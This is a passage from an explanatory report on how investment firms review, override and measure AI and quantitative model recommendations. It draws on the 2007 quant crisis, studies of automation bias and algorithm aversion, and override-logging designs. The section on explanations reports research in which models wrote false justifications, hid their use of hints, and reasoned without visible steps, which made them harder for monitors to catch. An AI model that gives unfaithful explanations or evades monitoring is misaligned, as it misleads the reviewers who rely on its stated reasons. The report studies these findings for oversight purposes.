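Without borrowing, the strategy lost 6.85% over the first three days, about 7.6 times the typical size of its fluctuations in 2006. A manager had good reason to suspect that the model had stopped working. But a model of this type would have rated the opportunities as even better after each loss, because it bought whatever had fallen most.

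The next table shows how various decisions would have affected a fund worth 100 at Monday's close. The last column shows the results if there had been another loss on Friday as large as Thursday's. The calculation ignores trading costs and the effect of the fund's own sales on prices.

| Decision | Value after the actual rebound | Value if Friday had repeated Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every position | 92.6 | 66.3 |
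| Halve positions on Wednesday evening | 89.2 | 75.2 |
| Halve positions on Thursday evening | 83.8 | 70.6 |
| Sell everything on Thursday evening | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Halving positions on Wednesday would have reduced the fund's return by only about 3 points, because avoiding half of Thursday's loss would have partly offset missing half of Friday's gain. Waiting until Thursday evening would have reduced it by about 9 points. If the only possible outcomes for Friday were another large loss or the rebound, halving on Thursday evening would have raised the expected value only if the loss was at least twice as likely as the rebound.

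But Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut risk "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Managers could not know how large a rebound might be, and they had to think about survival as well as average returns. A fund that has lost a third of its money in four days may face demands from its lenders and withdrawals by its clients, which can force it to sell regardless of what its manager thinks of the model.

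The decision was disastrous partly because so many funds made it at the same time. Khandani and Lo suspect that the losses began when one or more large portfolios had to be sold quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Other funds with similar holdings then lost money and reduced their own positions, which pushed prices further in the same direction. Kane and Enos (2008), in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, also blame forced reductions in borrowing and panic selling. They found that portfolios which normally moved independently had become more than 80% correlated.

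Not all of these sales were overrides. Some funds had exceeded limits set by their lenders, and others had rules that required them to sell after a certain loss. The episode therefore can't show how much human judgement alone cost.

Intervening earlier might have worked better. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before borrowing, had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as funds put more money into the same opportunities. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund would have had to use borrowing to invest more than four times as much for each dollar of its own. A manager who noticed this could have reduced positions gradually, before other funds were trying to sell the same stocks. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a fund that cut back years too early would have given up a lot of profit.

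In a later paper, Khandani and Lo (2010) simulated portfolios based on five common measures for ranking stocks, three of value and two of momentum. The trouble for these portfolios began in July and continued past the quick rebound until the end of 2007. A fund that relied on such measures might therefore have saved money by cutting its positions in August, even if it missed the gains on the 10th.

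## Do reviewers notice when the AI is wrong?

People catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but they also reject some of its good advice. How closely they follow the advice seems to depend little on how good it is, and written explanations have not reliably helped. Most of the evidence comes from students, savers and executives rather than fund managers.

### What a review has to achieve

A review makes the remaining trades safer only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the bad recommendations than of the good ones. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them faulty, and two reviewers each reject 20. If the first reviewer picks the 20 at random, they will on average reject 2 of the faulty ones, leaving 8 among the remaining 80, which is still 10%. If the second can tell good from bad fairly well, a smaller share of the remaining trades will be faulty.

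| | Rejects at random | Can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations rejected (out of 10) | 2 | 8 |
| Sound recommendations rejected (out of 90) | 18 | 12 |
| Recommendations accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Faulty share of those accepted | 10% | 2.5% |

The random reviewer cuts the number of faulty trades from 10 to 8, but only by cutting the total number of trades from 100 to 80. The firm could have done the same by cancelling every fifth trade. If it moves the money from the cancelled trades into the other 80 recommendations, it has as much money in faulty trades as before.

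Counting rejections does not show which reviewer is better, because both reject 20. The firm needs to know h, the share of faulty recommendations the reviewer rejects, and f, the share of sound ones. If a share b of all recommendations is faulty, the faulty share of those accepted is:

b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

This is smaller than b only if h is larger than f. Both are 20% for the random reviewer. For the better reviewer, h is 80% and f is 13%.

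As with broken-leg exceptions, reviewers with some skill at spotting faults may still not improve on the AI when most of its recommendations are sound. The bankers in the German savings-bank experiment probably reversed about half of the AI's wrong advice and less than a quarter of its right advice, but they were still slightly less accurate than the AI.

### Accepting too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In the example, a manager with this bias might approve all 100 recommendations. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to abandon a model after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. A manager with this aversion might reject all 100 after a bad quarter. Neither manager is separating good recommendations from bad ones.

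CFA Institute's *AI in Investment Management* (2025) recommends training investment teams to challenge AI outputs. This training is more likely to help if it teaches people what a faulty recommendation looks like, such as one based on an out-of-date share price. If it only makes them more suspicious, they will reject more of the sound recommendations as well as more of the faulty ones.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated automation bias in a simulated flight task in 1999. People with a reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events that it didn't flag, and followed its instructions when other instruments showed it was wrong. People without the aid did better. In Ming's forecasting pilot, more than half of the people with access to a language model deferred to it, so investors may behave similarly.

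A reviewer can sensibly accept most of a model's output if the model is usually more accurate than they are. The bias is failing to check the output or ignoring clear signs of a fault.

### Losing faith in a model

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the phenomenon in its title and identified one of its causes. In five studies, about 2,400 people forecast either business students' success or US states' rank by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kind of data. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts or both alongside the actual results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

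The model outperformed people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Participants who saw both the model's and a person's results were still among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing a person's larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to rely on that person.

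Return forecasts are especially likely to provoke this reaction, because even a good model is often wrong. But a manager has a better excuse for giving up on a model than Dietvorst's participants had. Those participants could usually see within 10 or 15 forecasts that the model was better, whereas it can take years to show that an investment model still works.

Experience may not protect people from this error. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen, in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

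Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible, because most of Dietvorst's participants also chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. A firm's staff could therefore accept a new model too readily and then abandon it too soon, after its first bad quarter.

### A small amount of control

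People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its output, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; published in *Management Science* in 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict pupils' percentile ranks in a maths test. They told participants that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 points on average, and let them choose between its predictions and their own. The table shows how many chose the model.

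| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Laboratory study | Online study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 points each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 points each | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 points each | – | 68% |

Participants who could change the model's forecasts also forecast more accurately. This was because more of them used the model, so it does not show that their changes improved its forecasts. In a third study, people who had been required to stay within 10 points of the model forecast better after receiving feedback than people who had been allowed to change its forecasts freely.

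Limited control is therefore a promising way to reduce algorithm aversion, but it offers little protection against a faulty model. Someone who can move a forecast by only 2 points cannot correct one that is off by 30. Similarly, a manager who can change each position by only a tenth may be happier to use the model, but can't stop it from buying shares in a company that is about to go bankrupt.

### Going halfway towards the AI

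In an experiment on pension choices, most people moved towards the AI's advice, but only part of the way. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 investment products. Participants had a table of each product's past returns and volatility, and received a bonus based on a simulation that used those figures. After making a first choice, each person was randomly assigned to see either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o, both produced from the same table. They could then revise their own portfolio.

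After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved towards the AI's portfolio, on average about halfway. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to participants' final portfolios. The advice changed how much risk they took, but which recommendation they saw made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratios.

The aggressive portfolio had a flaw that participants could have found in the table. It put 30% of the money in one product and only 20% in another that had returned more over three years (33% against 26%) and been less volatile (21% against 27%). Under the rules of the simulation, swapping the two weights would have raised the expected return and lowered the risk.

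Choi and colleagues did not set out to test whether people would notice this, but there is little sign that people did. The weaker product was the only very high-risk one in the aggressive portfolio. The aggressive advice put 20 percentage points more in very high-risk products than the conservative advice did, and people who saw it ended up with 8 points more in those products. They therefore followed this part of the advice at least as closely as the rest.

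Many participants also misjudged their own portfolios. About 27% thought their first choice offered a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% were right. Those who wrongly believed this moved 14% of the way towards the AI's portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. But participants reported these beliefs after making their final choices, so some may have been justifying a decision to ignore the advice.

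People may move their forecasts roughly halfway toward an algorithm's, whether its advice is good or bad. Choi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's. The weight they gave the algorithm depended only weakly on how informative it was compared with their own knowledge. A reviewer who does this limits the damage from a bad forecast but loses much of the benefit of a good one.

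### Executives and Nvidia's share price

Consulting an AI system can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a 2025 experiment, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their answer. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than those of the people who had talked to peers.

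The accuracy result is weak evidence because everyone forecast the same company's shares. If the price had risen more, the optimists would have looked more accurate. The forecasters' increased optimism is more likely to generalise because it fits other research. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models expected recent trends in share prices to continue, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic and their ranges too narrow.

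### People and AI systems as fraud detectors

People can also miss warning signs that AI systems catch. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, asked 1,201 US adults to act as knowledgeable advisers on one of 12 investments. Six were fraudulent, including some with impossible returns, such as 40% a year with no volatility. Seven language models gave advice on the same investments in 3,360 conversations. The table shows how often each group endorsed the investment.

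| Type of investment | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 13–14% | 0% |
| Risky but legitimate | 41% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary stock or bond fund | 78% | 44% |

The imaginary client then put pressure on the adviser, for example by expressing enthusiasm or claiming to have done the research. Depending on the type of fraud and how the client had first asked, 16–26% of the people who had warned against the fraud now withheld their warning, compared with 0–8% for the models. The figures for people are self-reported, and the rates were lower when GPT-4o classified their written answers (4–12% for clients who had been enthusiastic from the start).

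The models succeeded partly because they were cautious, declining to endorse ordinary funds more than half the time. But they could also tell the investments apart, since they gave strong warnings about the frauds and almost none about the ordinary funds.

The participants were members of the public, so licensed advisers might do better. Real frauds are also rarely as obvious as those in the study, and participants did not have to check an AI's advice. Still, someone who misses an impossible return in a client's description would probably miss it in a model's recommendation too. For blatant frauds, a firm might gain more by having an AI system check its staff's work than the reverse.

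### Do explanations help?

The reasons behind a recommendation may not help reviewers judge it, though reviewers often ask for them. In the pension experiment, half of the participants also saw a short rationale for the AI's portfolio. With the rationale, 41% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to final portfolios, compared with 32% without it. This gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Even a real effect would show only that people followed the advice more closely, which doesn't mean they became better at telling good advice from bad.

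A model's explanation can be plausible without describing what caused its output. Suppose a language model recommends a retailer's shares and cites the company's rising profit margins. The cause may instead be a six-month rise in the share price, or later news about the company that was included in the model's training data. A reviewer who confirms that margins have risen may approve the trade without learning why the model recommended it.

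In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions to see whether models would disclose using them. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

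A model that fails to mention a hint has not necessarily invented its reasons. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape a model's written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

Newer models can also do more without writing their reasoning down, a trend the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns of in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In AISI tests reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote no steps and still solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. A written rationale for a trade may therefore leave out the steps that mattered most.

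Reading a model's reasoning can make a reviewer less accurate. Exame describes a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. The reviewer missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it saw the full written reasoning as well. OpenAI's documentation does not explain why or give the number of records. In other tests, access to the reasoning helped. The reviewer was an AI system, so the result may not apply to people.

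A better way to find the cause is to change an input and see whether the output changes. For the retailer, an analyst could rerun the model with flat profit margins but nothing else changed. If the model still recommends buying, rising margins were not decisive. If it stops recommending the shares when the analyst removes the recent price rise, it was probably following momentum.

The analyst should run each version several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. In the pension study, GPT-4o's most common portfolio appeared in only 16 of 100 responses to the same request. Running every version repeatedly takes much longer than reading an explanation, so a firm might reserve it for large or unusual positions.

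Explanations are still useful when they contain facts a reviewer can check. If an explanation mentions a contract that the retailer never signed, a reviewer who finds the error has a good reason to stop the trade, whether or not the contract affected the recommendation.

### False comfort and accountability

Requiring human review may do harm if reviewers can't do the job. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies on systems such as those that help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Green draws on research into how people use algorithms and concludes that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. The requirement still makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an agency may adopt one it should have rejected. When the system fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the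 junior official who approved the decision.

Green also points to the kind of time pressure the OCC warns about, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). At an investment firm, a promise that a manager approves every trade could reassure the investment committee so much that nobody insists on testing the model independently. If the manager then approves a faulty trade, the firm can blame the manager for the loss.

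Green's argument is strongest when reviewers have little time and no information beyond the model's inputs, and weaker when they have additional information, as the trade-credit lenders did. Green also writes about public agencies, whose decisions people often cannot avoid. Investors can usually move their money elsewhere, but only if they find out about the problem.

Green proposes restricting the use of algorithms rather than leaving decisions to them. Before adopting one, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. An investment committee could ask for the same evidence before approving a model, though a private firm has no equivalent of public approval.

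One reply to Green is that a named, accountable person has value even if their reviews never improve accuracy. Someone whose career depends on the model also has a reason to get it tested. Since December 2019, UK investment firms have had to name senior managers who are accountable for parts of the business, and the regulator can penalise those who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

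Green also recognises reasons other than accuracy for involving people, such as responding to individual circumstances. That matters more to a defendant awaiting trial than to a fund buying shares, but it could matter to a client who wants advice about retirement savings.

A manager who lacks the standing to get a faulty model changed is accountable in name only, and is likely to be blamed for other people's mistakes. Accountability can also encourage automation bias. If a firm punishes managers for overruling a model that turns out to be right, but excuses them for following one that turns out to be wrong, the safest choice for their careers is to approve everything the model recommends.

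## How can an override be designed so that its value can be measured?

A firm can measure an override by saving the model's recommendation before anyone changes it, then tracking what the unchanged portfolio would have earned. The difference between the two portfolios' returns is what the override added or lost. These records are easy to keep, but if an overlay adds 0.5% a year, it could take more than sixty years to distinguish that gain from luck, so a firm learns more from a log of many small decisions. Large hedge funds say that people still make the important judgements, but disclose much less about what those judgements earn.

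### Five kinds of override

| What the person does | Failure it addresses | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects an input | Wrong or out-of-date data | Little, if a second source confirms the new figure |
| Blocks a trade | A decisive fact the model lacks | The gain the model expected |
| Cuts position sizes | Forecasts that may have become less reliable | The same proportion of any gain |
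| Switches the model off | A coding error, or use outside the model's purpose | All of the model's gains, plus the cost of selling and buying back |
| Adds a trade | An opportunity outside the model's data | Up to the whole position |

Correcting an input is the easiest override to justify and to abuse. In the earlier example of a share whose price implied growth of 4% a year, someone who changed the growth input to 6% would double the model's valuation without appearing to overrule the model. *Capturing emerging and novel risks in credit provisioning* (2025), which is about how banks estimate loan losses, distinguishes adjustments within the modelling process, which get an independent review, from adjustments to a finished result. A fund could make a similar distinction by running corrected facts through the model and treating changed opinions as overrides.

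Cutting every position in half also halves the return above the risk-free rate and its volatility, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same. The cut limits losses, but it improves the ratio only if the manager makes it before bad periods and reverses it before good ones.

Switching a model off creates the same problem of deciding when to go back, and some funds that switched theirs off missed the rebound of August 2007. Some evidence supports giving people more control in recessions. CFA Institute's *Bridging the Fundamental–Quant Divide* (2022) cites a study by Simona Abis in which quantitative US equity funds beat funds run by people outside recessions but trailed them during recessions. The data covered 2000 to 2017, a period with only two US recessions.

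Letting people add trades that the model didn't recommend gives no protection against a faulty model. A firm that allows this should measure the returns on added trades separately, so that a lucky purchase doesn't hide the returns lost by blocking good recommendations.

### Keeping the record

Suppose a model recommends raising a fund's holding in a drug company from 1% to 3%. The company has just announced that its head of research is leaving, and the manager wants to stop at 2%. The firm could record the override in five steps:

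1. Save the model's recommendation, with the time and the model version, before the manager sees it.
2. Write down the reason for the change and the fact the model lacks, in this case the resignation.
3. Apply a size limit. The firm might let a manager change any holding by up to 1% of the fund without further approval.
4. Set an expiry date, such as 30 days, after which the fund returns to whatever the model then recommends.
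5. Keep running the unaltered portfolio on paper, and compare the two.

The value of the override, D, is:

D = Σ(a_i − m_i)r_i

Here a_i is the share of the fund actually in asset i, m_i is the share the model recommended and r_i is the asset's return. The sum has to include whatever the manager did with the spare money. If the drug company's shares fell 12% and the manager had put the other 1% of the fund into an index fund that gained 1%, the override added 0.12% + 0.01% = 0.13% of the fund's value.

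A recommendation saved only after the review may already include someone's changes. Unauthorised changes to the model itself, like those at Two Sigma, are harder to catch, so the firm also needs to save the model version.

Writing down the fact that the model seems to have missed, such as a resignation, lets an analyst check whether the model had already processed it. The firm can later sort its overrides by reason and see whether those based on a specific fact did better than those based on a bad feeling.

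The size limit stops one decision from dominating the record. The firm still needs an exception for emergencies, such as an imminent bankruptcy, and a senior colleague needs to review each use of it.

An expiry date makes someone defend an override that would otherwise continue out of habit. A manager who wants to extend the override should make a new entry with a fresh reason.

The paper portfolio needs realistic trading costs, or it will look better than a real one. It also needs its own running list of holdings. Many models take existing positions into account, so a model that receives holdings altered by overrides will soon recommend different trades than it would have without them.

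Investment firms can measure the value of an override more easily than lenders, who never learn whether a customer they refused would have repaid. When someone blocks a trade, the stock still has a market price every day, so the firm can estimate what the trade would have returned. The estimate is less reliable when the fund's order would have been large enough to move the price.

### A template from bank supervision

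UK banks already have detailed rules for adjusting models. These are in *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect on 17 May 2024 and covers banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, along with similar building societies and a few investment firms. It does not apply to most fund managers, but they could borrow from it.

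The full text, *Model risk management principles for banks*, uses the term *post-model adjustment* for overlays, overrides and any other change to a model's output that makes up for a risk the model misses. Its expectations match most of the five steps:

| Step | What the PRA expects of banks | What a fund would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Save the recommendation | Results with and without the adjustment | A copy from before the review |
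| Give a reason | A clear justification, open to independent review | The fact the model lacks |
| Limit the size | Criteria for calculating the adjustment | A maximum |
| Set an expiry date | Criteria for reducing or removing the adjustment, and triggers for revalidating the model if it lasts too long | A date |
| Compare | Analysis of how adjustments performed | Returns on the unaltered portfolio |

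The PRA treats repeated adjustments as a possible sign that the model needs rebuilding, as SR 11-7 did. If a fund's managers keep blocking purchases of companies that have already agreed to a takeover, the firm should add takeover news to the model's inputs. For a model with serious faults, the PRA suggests restrictions short of switching it off. For example, a fund could let the model trade large companies but not small ones.

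Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) 2022 draft, reviewers of a recurring adjustment were to consider every way of testing its performance, including stress tests and backtests, and choose the most suitable. In the final version, the review only has to check whether the outputs are plausible, although performance analysis remains part of routine monitoring. *PS6/23* (2023) explains that the PRA made the change to keep the rules proportionate, after some respondents warned against discouraging useful adjustments. A fund faces the same trade-off, because a manager with ten minutes before the market opens will not fill in a long form. A few fields should be enough for a small override.

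Banks don't always have these controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026) told banks with their own capital models to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 as well. Vivian Lagan writes in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that overlays specific to stress tests have rarely had the required written reasons, approval and triggers for removal. Lagan works for Grant Thornton, which advises banks on model risk.

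Current US guidance has no equivalent procedure, but in SR 26-2 the Federal Reserve and OCC advise testing the expert judgement built into a model against outcomes. That advice applies equally to the judgement of someone who changes the model's output afterwards.

### How slowly evidence accumulates

If the fund beats its paper version by d a year on average, and the volatility of that difference is s, the expected t-statistic after T years is:

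t = (d / s)√T

If an overlay adds 0.5% a year with 2% volatility in the difference, d/s is 0.25, so the expected t reaches 2 when √T = 8, or after 64 years. Even then, luck would leave the measured t below 2 about half the time. The firm would need about 129 years for an 80% chance of passing the test. After five years, this useful overlay would still have a 29% chance of showing a loss.

Counting successes can be faster. An override succeeds if it earns more than the model's recommendation would have. With no skill, the success rate after n independent decisions has a standard error of 0.5/√n. A rate of 55% is two standard errors above 50% when:

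n = (2 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 400

A manager who makes 100 independent overrides a year would reach 400 in four years, while a manager who makes one big decision a year would need 400 years. An 80% chance of detecting the skill requires about twice as many decisions.

Splitting a year's result into separate decisions does not create evidence by itself. If all the overrides were the same size, with equal gains and losses, the yearly difference in return would be just as informative as the log. But sizes vary in practice, and a large position can drown out the rest. With override sizes w_i, the evidence in the yearly total is only as strong as it would be from this many equal-sized decisions:

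(Σw_i)² / Σw_i²

The table applies this to a manager who makes 100 overrides a year and is right 55% of the time.

| Size of the largest override compared with each of the other 99 | Equivalent number of equal overrides | Years for the yearly totals to reach t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 | 4 |
| 10 times as large | 60 | 7 |
| 30 times as large | 17 | 24 |

A log that counts each decision equally would still take four years in all three cases. It also lets the firm compare each blocked stock with others in the same sector, which removes some of the noise from general market movements.

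A success rate does not measure how much money overrides make or lose, however. The reviewer in the earlier broken-leg example was right in only 16% of overrides and still saved money. A manager who is right about small positions but wrong about the biggest one can have a high success rate and still lose money. The log should therefore also record the gain or loss from each override.

Decisions also have to be independent. A manager who blocks 40 airline stocks on the same morning because of one worry about fuel prices has made closer to one decision than 40. If the average correlation between the outcomes is ρ, then n decisions are equivalent to about n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair would reduce 400 decisions to the equivalent of 80.

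Choosing the manager with the best record out of many creates the same selection problem that inflates backtest results. Among 20 managers with no skill, there is a 37% chance that at least one will have a t-statistic above 2.

### Disasters too rare to measure

Some overrides matter mainly in a crisis that may not happen while the firm is keeping records. Suppose a manager's policy of switching a model off at certain warning signs costs 0.3% a year in missed gains but prevents a 30% loss once every 50 years, on average. The policy is worth having because it saves an average of 0.6% a year, twice what it costs.

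But there is an 82% chance that the first ten years will pass without a disaster. If the annual cost varies by about 0.3 percentage points, the t-statistic after ten quiet years will be about −3.2, which looks like conclusive evidence that the policy loses money. The log of individual decisions won't help either, because it will contain only false alarms. If the disaster does happen, a single success can't show whether the manager was skilful or lucky.

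A firm can get some evidence of a reviewer's skill sooner by planting faults in recommendations it never intends to trade. Suppose a reviewer rejects 40 of 50 faulty recommendations and 10 of 50 sound ones. The rejection rates differ by 60 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so the firm would know that the reviewer can spot these faults, but not whether the reviewer would recognise a kind of failure that nobody had thought to plant. Reviewers may also be more alert when they expect a test.

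### What firms say they do

Several large hedge funds described their use of AI at a Bloomberg conference in New York in October 2026. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but discourages them from letting it form investment theses on its own. Some Citadel teams have nevertheless built AI versions of themselves that do their own research. AI Street reported that Citadel's previous technology chief had said the firm did not want portfolio managers "offloading their human investment judgment to AI".

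Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned the conference about "cognitive surrender", in which staff come to depend too much on AI output. Charlie Flanagan, chief AI officer at Balyasny, told a panel that even the best systems would be unproductive if staff didn't trust them or know how to use them, The Daily Upside reported.

Bridgewater uses AI in two ways. In one research system, AI agents suggest questions and supporting evidence, and investors decide which to pursue (Robinson, 2026, *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*). The system saves the findings for later research. In the AIA Labs Macro Strategy, AI generates the investment logic itself. Bridgewater warns in its risk disclosure for that strategy that AI outputs "will inevitably contain a degree of inaccuracy and error".

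Other firms have some of what they would need to measure overrides. Robinson reports that the investment firm Coatue has kept decades of notes on its decisions and their outcomes, which its AI systems now use as context. At Redding Ridge, part of the asset manager Apollo, AI prepares loan portfolios that are 80% to 90% complete, and managers refine the rest. If Redding Ridge saved each draft, it could later compare the draft's performance with the final portfolio's.

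None of these accounts includes such a comparison. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* page describes systems that manage billions of dollars and are "generating alpha". According to AI Street, the firm's chief executive said in March 2025 that this alpha was uncorrelated with what its people produced. Even if true, both claims concern the AI's own returns, not the value of human changes to its trades. The CFA Institute article argued in 2022 that quantitative managers test their models thoroughly but tend to test their own interventions less rigorously. Its author works for Essentia, which sells analysis of managers' decisions.

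### Funds without a human decision-maker

According to Ai Funds (2026), BAILA, the model that runs its exchange-traded fund, picks about 40 to 60 stocks from the 1,000 most heavily traded in the US, reviews them weekly and can move money into cash when it estimates that risk has risen. In other funds, a manager would make this kind of cut in positions.

CNA's *AI-powered stock funds bet bots can pick stocks faster and better* reports that the fund gained 2.7% between its launch on 21 August 2026 and mid-October, while the S&P 500 gained 1.1%. If the fund's returns typically differ from the index's by 10 percentage points a year, a gap of about 4 points in either direction would be normal over eight weeks, so this 1.6-point lead is almost no evidence of skill.

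Two funds from FINQ have longer records and much larger gains. From February to mid-October, one rose 24% and the other 25%, while the S&P 500 rose 11%. The second fund holds long and short positions of equal size, so the index is a poor benchmark for it. These results cover only eight months of a rising market. An "AI-enhanced" fund from Pictet, which uses AI more cautiously, gained 14.8% over a similar period. CNA counts fewer than six funds that rely solely on AI, with about $30 million in total.

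Outsiders also can't easily tell how much people intervene. FINQ (2026) says that its AI selects, weights and rebalances the stocks autonomously. But FINQ's *Supplement to the Summary Prospectuses* (2026), filed with the SEC, added a second human portfolio manager for the same funds in March. The filing doesn't show whether either manager has ever overruled the AI.

Comparing the returns of FINQ's funds with those of Pictet's can't isolate the value of human involvement, because the models and holdings differ too. A fund run entirely by AI could measure that value by trading exactly as its model recommends while a manager records the changes they would have made. A firm that is unsure whether to let a manager overrule its model could run the same trial before risking clients' money on the manager's changes.
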